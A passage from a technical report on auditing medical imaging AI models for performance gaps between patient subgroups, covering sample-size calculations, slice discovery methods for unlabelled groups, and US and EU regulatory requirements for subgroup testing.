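(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.09 + 0.09)/0.05² ≈ 617

ill patients per group for 80% power, or 12,340 patients per group at 5% prevalence. If one sensitivity is really 88%, the number rises to about 1,340 ill patients, because the true gap is closer to the margin. An auditor who wants to show only that one particular group isn't served much worse can use a one-sided version, called a noninferiority test. With equal sensitivities of 90%, that takes 446 ill patients per group.

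Singh and colleagues suggest the reversed test for developers who want to conclude that their model is fair, and the ordinary one for outside auditors looking for unfairness. Cherian and Candès (2023) make a similar distinction for audits of many groups in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. When they flag badly served groups, they limit the share of flags that are false. To certify groups as adequately served, they require confidence bounds that hold for all the groups at once, because wrongly certifying a group does more harm than wrongly flagging one.

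Two large British studies of Google's mammography system show how hard it is to reveal a gap between subgroups when the disease is rare. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 115,973 women, of whom 2,001 had cancer. They compared its sensitivity with that of the first human reader within each subgroup, using a noninferiority margin of 5 percentage points.

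In two subgroups, the results did not show that the system's sensitivity was adequate. Among women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the reader's, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. Among women from the most deprived areas, it was 7 points higher, but the interval ran from 10.3 points lower to 24.4 points higher. This second interval is too wide to show that the system performed adequately or that it performed poorly. Comparing the system with a reader also does not show whether both miss more cancers in one group than in another.

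The companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), analysed 45,602 women, including 723 with cancer. It found no notable differences across subgroups between two human readers and one reader working with the system. But 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers, and the subgroup scanned on Siemens machines had only 35. Sensitivity in the Siemens subgroup was 5.7 points lower with the system, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so the result is compatible with both a serious loss and no harm.

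### What to do when a group is too small

The easiest remedy is often to select ill patients directly. If a hospital needs 197 ill patients from a group to measure sensitivity, it can search its records for confirmed diagnoses instead of collecting 3,940 patients to get 197 who are ill. The search must include cases that doctors first missed on the scan and found later. Otherwise the sample will contain mostly obvious disease, and the test will overestimate the model's sensitivity.

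For their test set, Sutariya and Petersen drew 35 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all the available X-rays where there were fewer. With 35 ill patients per group, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more in a single disease. Combining the diseases gave each racial group roughly 300 X-rays with some finding, and Sutariya and Petersen detected a significant racial gap in how often the model wrongly reported "no finding". When single diseases are too rare to test separately, an auditor can therefore measure how often the model misses disease of any kind, although the combined figure may hide a gap in one disease.

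Pooling patients from several hospitals also helps. If one hospital sees 40 ill patients from a group each year, it needs about five years to reach 197, while five such hospitals together need about one. The auditor should compare the groups within each hospital before combining the results. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90% for everyone at one hospital and 70% for everyone at another. If 80% of Group A's ill patients attend the first hospital and 80% of Group B's attend the second, the pooled sensitivities are 86% and 74%. Group B's patients do get worse results, but because the gap comes from the hospital they attend, the remedy is to fix the model at the second hospital, not to collect more images from Group B.

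Statistical pooling, or shrinkage, uses information from other groups without adding patients. Adu Bonsu combines each small subgroup's own result with the average of related subgroups, giving the subgroup's result more weight when it is more reliable. If a group has 12 ill patients and a measured sensitivity of 75%, and the average is 90%, such a method might give an estimate of 86%. This reduces false alarms, but it also moves the estimate for a group that the model serves badly closer to the average. Pooling is therefore useful for deciding which groups to study next, but it is weak evidence that a group is safe.

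If none of this yields enough patients, the auditor should publish the number of ill patients, the interval and the smallest detectable gap, and record the result as inconclusive. The overall score can't replace the missing evidence. Walston and colleagues calculate that a model with 84% overall sensitivity could have a sensitivity as low as 66% in women if women made up 47% of the ill patients. For a group that made up 14% of the ill patients, sensitivity could be zero.

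## How are gaps found in groups that nobody has labelled?

An auditor can compare groups only if the test data record who belongs to them. If they don't, an algorithm can sort the images into clusters of similar images, and the auditor can look for clusters in which the model makes many mistakes. This method is called slice discovery, and a "slice" is any set of images that share a characteristic. It has exposed real weaknesses in chest X-ray models, but it also produces false leads, so each suspect cluster needs checking on new patients.

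### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Hidden stratification means that one diagnostic label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. The classic example is pneumothorax in CXR-14, where models use the chest drain as a shortcut. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a CNN with an overall AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist then labelled which test images showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

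About 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients, even though an untreated collapsed lung is far more dangerous.

An overall score can also hide weaker performance on a disease subtype when no shortcut is involved. A hip-fracture model in the same paper detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total.

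Subgroup labels can be missing because experts' time is expensive or because privacy concerns keep race or age out of a dataset. Converting a scan to an ordinary image file also discards the header that names the scanner. Many public labels come from radiologists' reports, which often leave out minor findings. CheXpert, for example, has no labels for chest drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second network to recognise them. That network had an AUROC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, and the study kept only the X-rays on which it was most confident.

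The radiologist had spotted the drain problem by looking through the model's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a simple clustering algorithm on the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so an auditor comparing the two would have had reason to check the drains. On bone and joint X-rays, the same algorithm failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest.

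### From images to a suspect group

Slice discovery starts by turning each image into a vector, using either the model under audit or a separate encoder such as CLIP. Most methods then reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions, which makes them easier to cluster.

The next step is to cluster the images, taking the model's errors into account. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a widely used way to do this. For each image, their algorithm gives every cluster a weight:

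weight = (cluster's share of images) × (fit of the vector) × [(fit of the true label) × (fit of the prediction)]^γ

Suppose the model has missed an ill patient, and two equally large clusters contain only ill patients. The patient's image fits Cluster 1 twice as well as it fits Cluster 2, but the model misses 10% of patients in Cluster 1 and 80% in Cluster 2. With γ = 0, only appearance counts, and the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of Cluster 1. With γ = 1, the weights are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the patient probably belongs in Cluster 2. A larger γ gives clusters with more extreme error rates, but the images within each cluster may have less in common.

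The auditor then ranks the clusters by error and looks for what the images in the worst ones share. A clinician can examine the images, or a program can list the recorded attributes that are unusually common in those clusters. Domino can also suggest a phrase to describe a cluster, because CLIP represents text and images in the same space. In tests on photographs, its first suggestion was right 35% to 41% of the time, depending on why the model was failing.

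Finally, the auditor has to confirm the gap, because an algorithm that groups errors together will exaggerate it. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A cluster containing only the other 10% would suggest that the model always fails on such photographs. The auditor should therefore turn the cluster's description into a rule that doesn't depend on the model's output, such as "pneumothorax without a drain". Someone who hasn't seen the predictions can label new images by that rule, and the auditor can then compare error rates as for any known group.

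### ECG wires as a shortcut

*Slicing Through Bias* shows how clustering can lead to an explanation nobody had proposed. Olesen and colleagues clustered ill and healthy patients separately, using the model's vectors, and ranked the clusters by Brier score. One of their models detected atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. When they looked at its best and worst clusters, they noticed ECG wires on some patients' chests, so they labelled 100 images from each cluster.

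| | Best cluster | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with ECG wires | 99% | 50% |
| Healthy patients with ECG wires | 10% | 95% |

The model did well when ill patients had wires and healthy ones didn't, which suggests that it treated wires as a sign of disease. Finding this took only 400 labels, but the labellers were not radiologists. The team reports testing the model on patients matched for drains, but not on patients matched for wires.

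### Fifteen groups in one set of chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, published in October 2026, tested whether slice discovery exposes gaps that an audit of recorded groups would miss. The team trained a ResNet-50 CNN to detect an enlarged heart on 178,684 X-rays from CheXpert Plus, an extended version of CheXpert with unusually detailed patient records. They used CLIP vectors and the model's predictions to group 22,263 validation images into 15 clusters, then assigned 22,281 test images to the same clusters.

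Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 95% across 17 groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age and X-ray view. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60%. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11 of the 15 discovered groups differed significantly from all other patients in accuracy, and 7 did in sensitivity. The table shows five of the groups, with scores in percent.

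| Group | What was unusually common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 61 | 98 | 2 | 67 |
| A10 | Pacemakers, back-to-front view, positive predictions | 76 | 77 | 76 | 87 |
| A9 | Women, support devices, positive predictions | 77 | 59 | 83 | 81 |
| A0 | Men, high body mass index (BMI) | 89 | 10 | 95 | 77 |
| A6 | Unknown | 88 | 22 | 96 | 82 |

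Some of these gaps result from the clustering, which used the model's predictions but left out the true labels so that the method would work on unlabelled scans. If a cluster contains only patients whom the model flagged, the model's sensitivity there must be 100% and its specificity zero, however good the model is. Its accuracy is the share of patients in the cluster who are ill. Group A5 fits this description almost exactly, since about 61% of its patients had an enlarged heart.

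Testing on separate images doesn't remove the problem, because the test images were also grouped partly by their predictions. This should affect AUROC less, and AUROC differed significantly only in A5. Even there, the narrow range of scores within the group may have lowered it.

A group's description needs its own test, as group A0 shows. The model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts in this group, described as men with a high BMI, so the paper suggests that such patients' scans be read manually. But among all patients with a recorded BMI above 40, sensitivity was 47%, the same as in the whole test set, so high BMI alone doesn't explain the low detection rate.

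The descriptions are still useful. The team listed an attribute only if it was significantly linked to a group with an effect size of at least 0.3. For a yes-or-no attribute, the effect size was Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ is the proportion of the group with the attribute, and p₂ is the proportion outside it. An attribute found in 50% of a group and 35% of other patients just passes the threshold, with h = 0.305. X-ray view and support devices had the strongest links to the groups, while sex was mildly linked to five groups and race was linked to only one. An audit by sex and race would therefore have missed much of the variation between images.

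In one check, the team added artificial lines and hospital tags to X-rays so that the marks correlated with disease in the training data. The clustering separated all four combinations of marks. In a second check, they retrained the model with GroupDRO to improve its performance on group A10, and balanced accuracy for patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so chance could explain that gain.

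An earlier paper from the same group, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), reports an even more striking cluster of 738 skin lesions on which a CNN was only 5% accurate. Only 17 were malignant, so the model raised at least 680 false alarms. Predictions helped form this cluster too, so it may be largely a collection of false alarms.

### Clusters based on appearance alone

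Leaving predictions out of the clustering avoids that circularity. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, clustered skin photographs, mammograms and other images using only vectors from a trained model. They found seven clusters in HAM10000, the skin-image dataset, and the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the clusters where it could be calculated.

The paper treats a high Brier score as a sign of poor reliability, but the score also depends on how common the disease is. In the cluster with the worst Brier score, 0.226, 36% of lesions were malignant. Predicting a 36% chance of malignancy for every lesion in that cluster would give a Brier score of 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.23, so the model was barely more useful there than knowing the cancer rate. The AUROC of 0.61 supports this, although the published percentages suggest that the cluster may have held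 as few as 77 lesions.

The clusters matched sex and age only weakly, but Masroor and colleagues used them in place of demographic groups in six training methods designed to improve fairness. In five of the six, the average AUROC gap between demographic groups was narrower with the clusters than with demographic labels. The gap fell from 8.2 to 6.7 points with the best method and grew from 9.5 to 10.6 with the sixth.

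They also prove that a group's average loss, the measure of error used in training, can't exceed that of the worst cluster if each demographic group consists of whole clusters. Every skin cluster contained both men and women, so the guarantee doesn't cover either sex. An audit by sex is still needed even if every cluster has a low error.

### How many of the finds are real?

Chance alone makes some clusters look worse than others. More studies could adopt the control that Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) used in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. They grouped X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail, then compared these clusters with random ones of the same size and with the same share of ill patients. AUROC varied more across the real clusters, sometimes nearly twice as much, so the random clusters still produced at least half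 as much variation. In the October 2026 experiment, a comparison with random groups that had the same mix of predictions and diagnoses would have shown how much of each gap came from the grouping rather than from chance.

Plumb and colleagues measured false finds directly by training models on artificial images of simple shapes and giving each model one to three deliberate weaknesses. Domino found 64% of the weaknesses, and 7% of the clusters it returned were false. Their own method, PlaneSpot, found 88%, and 2% of its clusters were false. On everyday photographs, Domino found only 38% and PlaneSpot 48%, even under a more lenient standard. The team couldn't calculate a false-find rate for the photographs because those models might have had other, unknown weaknesses. Weaknesses were generally harder to find when they affected rare groups or when the model had several.

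Even when a cluster is real, the person describing it can get it wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students clusters of everyday photographs and asked where the model was failing. The researchers then checked each answer on other images and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower in the group the answer described. Of the answers based on Domino's clusters, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random collections of errors.

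Students were no more likely to answer correctly when a cluster seemed to have a clear theme. All three students who saw the same cluster agreed on its theme only a quarter of the time. Clinicians may do better with X-rays, but the differences between scans can also be harder to see. When no theme is found, as with group A6, the hospital has no description to test on new patients and no obvious remedy.

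### Does a separate encoder help with an under-trained model?

When a model's sensitivity differs between two groups, its vectors for ill patients must also be distributed differently in those groups, because the last layer classifies each patient from the vector alone. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument in general form. A 30-point gap in sensitivity requires a total variation distance of at least 0.3 between the two distributions.

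That may not be enough for clustering to reveal the group. Suppose an under-trained model detects 90% of 1,000 ill patients in a large group and 60% of 100 in a small one. It misses 100 patients from the large group and 40 from the small one. If the model's vectors separate patients only by whether it detected their illness, 71% of the cluster of missed patients will come from the large group, and an auditor could easily overlook the small one.

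Clustering only the errors may help if the vectors also capture what distinguishes the small group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) does this, and on the Waterbirds photographs it beat the method by Sohoni and colleagues at recovering known groups by up to about 65 percentage points.

A separate encoder could supply the missing information, and most of the evidence supports using one. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared encoders by precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the group the auditor is looking for. On photographs, two separate encoders beat the model's own vectors by nearly 15 points. On chest X-rays, the model's own vectors did worst when the group was rare in training or had faulty labels, but they were competitive when a shortcut caused the gap, probably because a model has to represent a feature to rely on it.

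Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, came closest to testing an under-trained group. They trained small CNNs from scratch on 1,000 X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. Only 2% of the X-rays that showed the condition were side views. They then clustered the test images using BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and captions. Precision-at-10 was 0.62, compared with 0.30 if the auditor looked at all the errors together. When faulty labels caused the errors, precision-at-10 was 0.67 with or without clustering.

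These scores are optimistic, because Liu and colleagues reported whichever of up to five clusters best matched the group they already knew about, and a real auditor wouldn't know which cluster to choose. The researchers also didn't try the CNNs' own vectors, so the experiment can't show how much the separate encoder contributed.

A separate encoder works better than the model's own vectors on some datasets but not on others. Sohoni and colleagues looked for blond men, a group on which a model did badly, in a set of face photographs. Blond men made up 14% of the best-matching cluster when the vectors came from the model itself, and 93% when they came from a network pre-trained on a large collection of photographs. But on their other three datasets, including one of skin lesions, the model's own vectors gave better results.

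The choice of encoder also affects which groups appear. In the October 2026 study, accuracy gaps were similar with CLIP and BiomedCLIP, but 4 of the 15 groups found with BiomedCLIP were linked to lung diseases, compared with none for CLIP. Running several encoders, including the model's own, should reveal more than running one. None of these experiments used an under-trained ViT, and a separate encoder may also have seen few images of the group at risk. If a hospital suspects that a model performs badly on a particular group, labelling some of those patients is a more reliable test than waiting for them to appear as a cluster.

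## What must be shown before clinical use, and what do developers report?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect developers to describe their training data and to test imaging models on different groups of patients, but most of the detailed expectations are recommendations or don't apply yet. Neither US nor EU rules call for a learning curve for each group or for repeated training runs. From August 2028, EU law will require makers of new imaging models to document the computing power they used for training, but not to publish it.

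### Binding rules in the United States

US law treats software that analyses scans to help diagnose disease as a medical device. Most such software is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. It usually reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that the earlier device doesn't have to use AI, as long as the new one has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. In principle, a new model could match the earlier device's average accuracy and also reproduce its accuracy gaps between patient groups.

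FDA can add special controls, which are binding conditions for one type of device. FDA (2020) assigned class II to software that sorts a radiologist's queue, concluding that special controls and the general rules for devices would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires the maker to summarise its performance tests, with confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty. The maker must also include separate analyses by relevant confounders, such as lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment.

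A similar rule covers medical image analysers, which mark suspicious areas on a scan for a human reader. Their test data must contain enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each, with confidence intervals. The rule's examples of such groups include patients with other diseases and images acquired in different ways. Makers of both kinds of software therefore have a binding reason to compare scanners, but they have to compare results by sex, age or race only if these count as relevant confounders or important groups.

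FDA's 2026 order, *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*, created a device class for software that takes measurements from images and has a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out changes that the maker may later make without a new submission, which can include retraining. Retraining can change one group's score while the average stays the same, so a new gap between groups could go undetected if the plan checks only the average.

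A 2022 law also requires sponsors of some device studies to give FDA a diversity action plan. Developers often test imaging models on archived scans instead of recruiting patients, so this requirement may not apply to them. After a device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to FDA. Subgroup gaps are hard to detect from these reports because each missed case looks like an ordinary error. If a model misses 20 more patients a year in one group than in another, only a comparison of the groups would reveal the pattern.

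### What FDA recommends

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance detailing its expectations for AI devices. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. For the previous fiscal year, FDA had placed it on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed.

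The final version won't be binding either. In its guidance, FDA uses "should" to mean "suggested or recommended, but not required". In April 2026, however, Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, told a conference that developers are required to train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients (MedTech Dive, 2026). The draft doesn't set a minimum number or share of training images for any group.

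FDA's recommendations are still much more detailed than the binding rules. FDA recommends that developers describe the patients in both the training and the test data by disease, sex, age, race and ethnicity, and list the hospitals and equipment. Test data should generally come from hospitals that supplied no training data. One hospital is usually too few, but three or more in different parts of the United States may be appropriate.

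FDA also asks how developers generated any synthetic data and why the data suit their purpose. To answer fully, developers using a generator like RoentGen-v2 would have to say how few real X-rays of Asian patients were in its training data.

Developers should explain who made the labels, whether the labellers worked independently and how much they disagreed. FDA doesn't ask for label error rates in each patient group, so its requirements don't cover a problem from the mammography experiment, where faulty labels in one group could lower sensitivity in every group without creating a gap between groups.

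Developers should plan their subgroup analysis in advance, generally covering sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. If a developer makes a specific claim about performance in a group, that group needs enough patients for adequate statistical power. Otherwise, FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers of patients", enough to give the results some meaning.

A developer could follow this advice and still learn little about whether a model misses disease more often in some groups than in others. With 50 ill patients per group, for example, a statistical test can reliably detect only very large differences in sensitivity. FDA recommends success criteria and adequate power for the main result, so a submission can have strong evidence on average performance but weak evidence on every subgroup.

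Some devices reject scans that they classify as poor quality, and FDA warns that many of these may be difficult cases. It suggests reporting the share of rejected scans and recalculating the results as if the model had got all of them wrong. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity on the scans it accepts from each of two machines, but rejects 2% of scans of ill patients from one machine and 15% from the other. Counting the rejected scans as misses lowers sensitivity to 88% on the first machine and 77% on the second, which reveals a gap of about 12 points.

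### Two EU laws and one date

In the EU, AI imaging devices fall under both the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act. The MDR requires the maker to show, through a clinical evaluation, that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but it doesn't set a minimum number of test patients for each subgroup. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs certification from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before they go on sale. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk because it needs this outside assessment.

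Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. The developer must assess whether enough data are available, look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data.

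These duties come closer than the MDR to addressing under-training, because they cover the quantity of data as well as its mix. However, "sufficiently representative" is still open to interpretation. A dataset whose mix of groups matches the population's could fit the phrase's everyday meaning but contain only a few dozen ill patients from the smallest group. Technical standards may eventually make the requirement more precise.

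The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, systems classed as high-risk because of their use must comply from 2 December 2027, and those classed as high-risk under product safety law from 2 August 2028. Imaging devices come under product safety law, so the 2028 date applies to them.

Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives 2 August 2027 as the earlier date for medical devices, which makes the delay one year. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) gives August 2026, but that was the original date for the use-based category. The duties will generally apply to a model already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. An older model could therefore stay in use after August 2028 without ever meeting Article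 10.

The United Kingdom regulates imaging software under its general device law and has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2021 its device regulator, the MHRA, joined FDA and Health Canada in publishing non-binding principles for machine learning. The principles include using data that represent the intended patients. In 2024 the MHRA launched AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to find out what evidence AI devices need and how to regulate them.

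### Learning curves, computing power and repeated runs

FDA and the EU both ask developers for some information about how they trained a model. The table compares FDA's draft guidance with the EU's AI Act, whose technical documentation requirements go beyond the data rules in Article 10.

| Information | FDA's draft guidance (recommended) | AI Act (binding from August 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for groups of patients | Yes | Yes |
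| Use of a pre-trained model | Yes, with its dataset | Yes |
| Error over the course of training | Yes, but not by patient group | Not specifically |
| Computing resources used for training | Not specifically | Yes |
| Learning curve for each patient group | No | No |
| Repeated training with different seeds | No | No |

The training curves that FDA recommends plot the model's error during training, separately for the training images and for the images used to tune the model. They can show that a developer stopped training while the average error was still falling. But a reviewer who sees only the average can't tell whether a small group's error was still falling after the average had levelled off.

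FDA's advice on pre-trained models has a similar limit. FDA says a developer should name the pre-training dataset and explain how it obtained the model, but the developer could do both without knowing how long the original team trained the network. FDA also asks for a description detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. This would presumably include the number of passes through the data in the clinical stage, but a developer that downloaded a foundation model with incomplete documentation may be unable to write such a description.

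FDA's tests of repeatability and reproducibility check whether a finished model gives consistent answers, for instance when staff scan the same patient twice or when an image shifts slightly. They don't replace repeated training, because a model can pass them even if training it again with another random seed would have produced a much worse score for one group.

The AI Act's requirement to document computing resources will give assessors information that published papers often omit. The total is hard to interpret by itself because an efficient training method like RETFound-Green's needs far less computation than others. The documentation goes to assessors and authorities, so a hospital choosing between two products may never see it.

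### What developers publish

Public records contain much less than regulators recommend. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Only 17 mentioned that the maker had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered a larger set of 692 devices, about three quarters of them in radiology. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% left out age. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered almost the same devices. More than half of the summaries didn't give the size of the training set, so readers couldn't judge whether a model had been trained on enough data.

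These reviews cover only public information. A company may have given FDA subgroup results in confidence, and an FDA reviewer may have asked for more. The devices also date from 2023 or earlier, before the draft guidance, so the figures can't show whether reporting has since improved. But a hospital choosing a product sees only the public information, so for most of these devices it would have to ask the company for subgroup results or run its own acceptance test.

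Reporting patients' demographics doesn't guarantee a useful comparison between groups, because some groups may be too small, as Walston and colleagues warned about tuberculosis datasets. Academic papers have similar gaps, and few of the fetal ultrasound studies mentioned earlier included a subgroup audit.

Voluntary standards are meant to fill some of these gaps. The best known for health data is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations that Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in 2024 after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Under these recommendations, people who compile datasets should describe who is in the data, who may be missing, and any limitations or biases they know about. Developers should identify groups at risk of worse performance and check how the model works for them.

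A dataset that followed these recommendations would make most of the checks in earlier sections easier. G-AUDIT, for example, can rank only recorded attributes. The recommendations are voluntary and don't cover training time or random seeds. The FDA also points developers to CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI, guidelines for reporting trials and early clinical tests of AI, but these also deal more with how a model is evaluated than how it is trained.

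### The case against stricter requirements

Many developers don't have the data that a stricter rule would require. Hospitals may not record race, or may remove it before sharing scans. Such a rule could exclude large archives that are otherwise useful, especially for rare diseases. FDA accepts that some characteristics will be unavailable, depending on where the data came from. It asks developers to explain why this information is missing, why the evidence is adequate without it, and how they have controlled the resulting risks.

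EU privacy law adds to the difficulty because it treats data on health and ethnicity as sensitive. Under strict conditions, the AI Act lets developers process such data to detect and correct bias, but this doesn't help if nobody recorded the data. A developer could instead collect demographic details for the test patients alone, which involves far fewer people than the training set.

The number of patients or amount of computing required is a stronger objection to some checks than to others. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 85% takes about 683 ill patients per group, or 2,732 for four groups of equal size. If the disease affects 5% of patients and the developer can't select ill patients from records, the test needs about 54,640 patients, with and without the disease. Retraining a foundation model also takes a lot of computing. Ilse and colleagues' largest chest X-ray training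 run took 41 hours on 32 processors, or about 1,300 processor-hours, so ten runs would take about 13,000.

A rule wouldn't have to require ten pre-training runs, though. Repeating only the fine-tuning usually takes much less compute, and plotting each group's error during training adds almost no work once the developer knows who belongs to which group.

Industry groups also argue that extra duties delay useful devices. MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, told EU leaders that the MDR already has rigorous requirements and that adding the AI Act would increase complexity and paperwork without raising standards. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* reports that in November 2025 the association asked for a delay until August 2029. According to Taylor Wessing, industry groups also wanted device law to be the only route for meeting the AI requirements, but the final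 compromise kept both laws in parallel.

The complaint about duplication may be fair for general paperwork such as risk management. It is less convincing for subgroup performance, because the MDR has no equivalent to the detailed duties in Article 10 of the AI Act on bias, data gaps and the statistical properties of training data. Documenting this work for the AI Act should add little for makers who already do it under the MDR, while the Act raises the standard for those who don't.

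The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to devices that use generative AI and discourage investment. The business federation also expects these devices to expand care in underserved communities. Delay does hurt patients who would otherwise have no radiologist to read their scans. But how much they would benefit depends on how well the model works for them, and a good average score can't establish that.

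In October 2025, a radiology AI maker asked FDA to exempt certain software for triage, detection and diagnosis from 510(k) premarket review in return for added special controls. In its comments, the American College of Radiology (ACR) suggested that accreditation could add a safeguard beyond the oversight of makers and devices. Accreditation of imaging departments could, for example, require local testing.

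MedTech Dive reports that staff cuts at FDA's device centre affected experts in AI and digital health, although some later got their jobs back. More documents from developers would be of little use without specialists to read them. FDA also acknowledges that testing before sale may not fully control the risks, because patients and equipment change. It encourages makers to monitor performance after sale, but generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the special controls for that device type include one.

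Regulators also have a principled reason to judge a device by its results rather than its training methods, since a model that performs well in every group is safe to use however few images or passes it took to train. This works when each group in the test set is large enough. For a group with 12 ill patients, the test results are too imprecise to distinguish a good model from a poor one, and the best evidence available may be the number of similar patients in the training data or how much results vary across random seeds. A regulator could therefore ask for training evidence only where a group is too small to test properly. It could also require the label to name that group, much as FDA's optional model card lists populations that the training or test data represent poorly.
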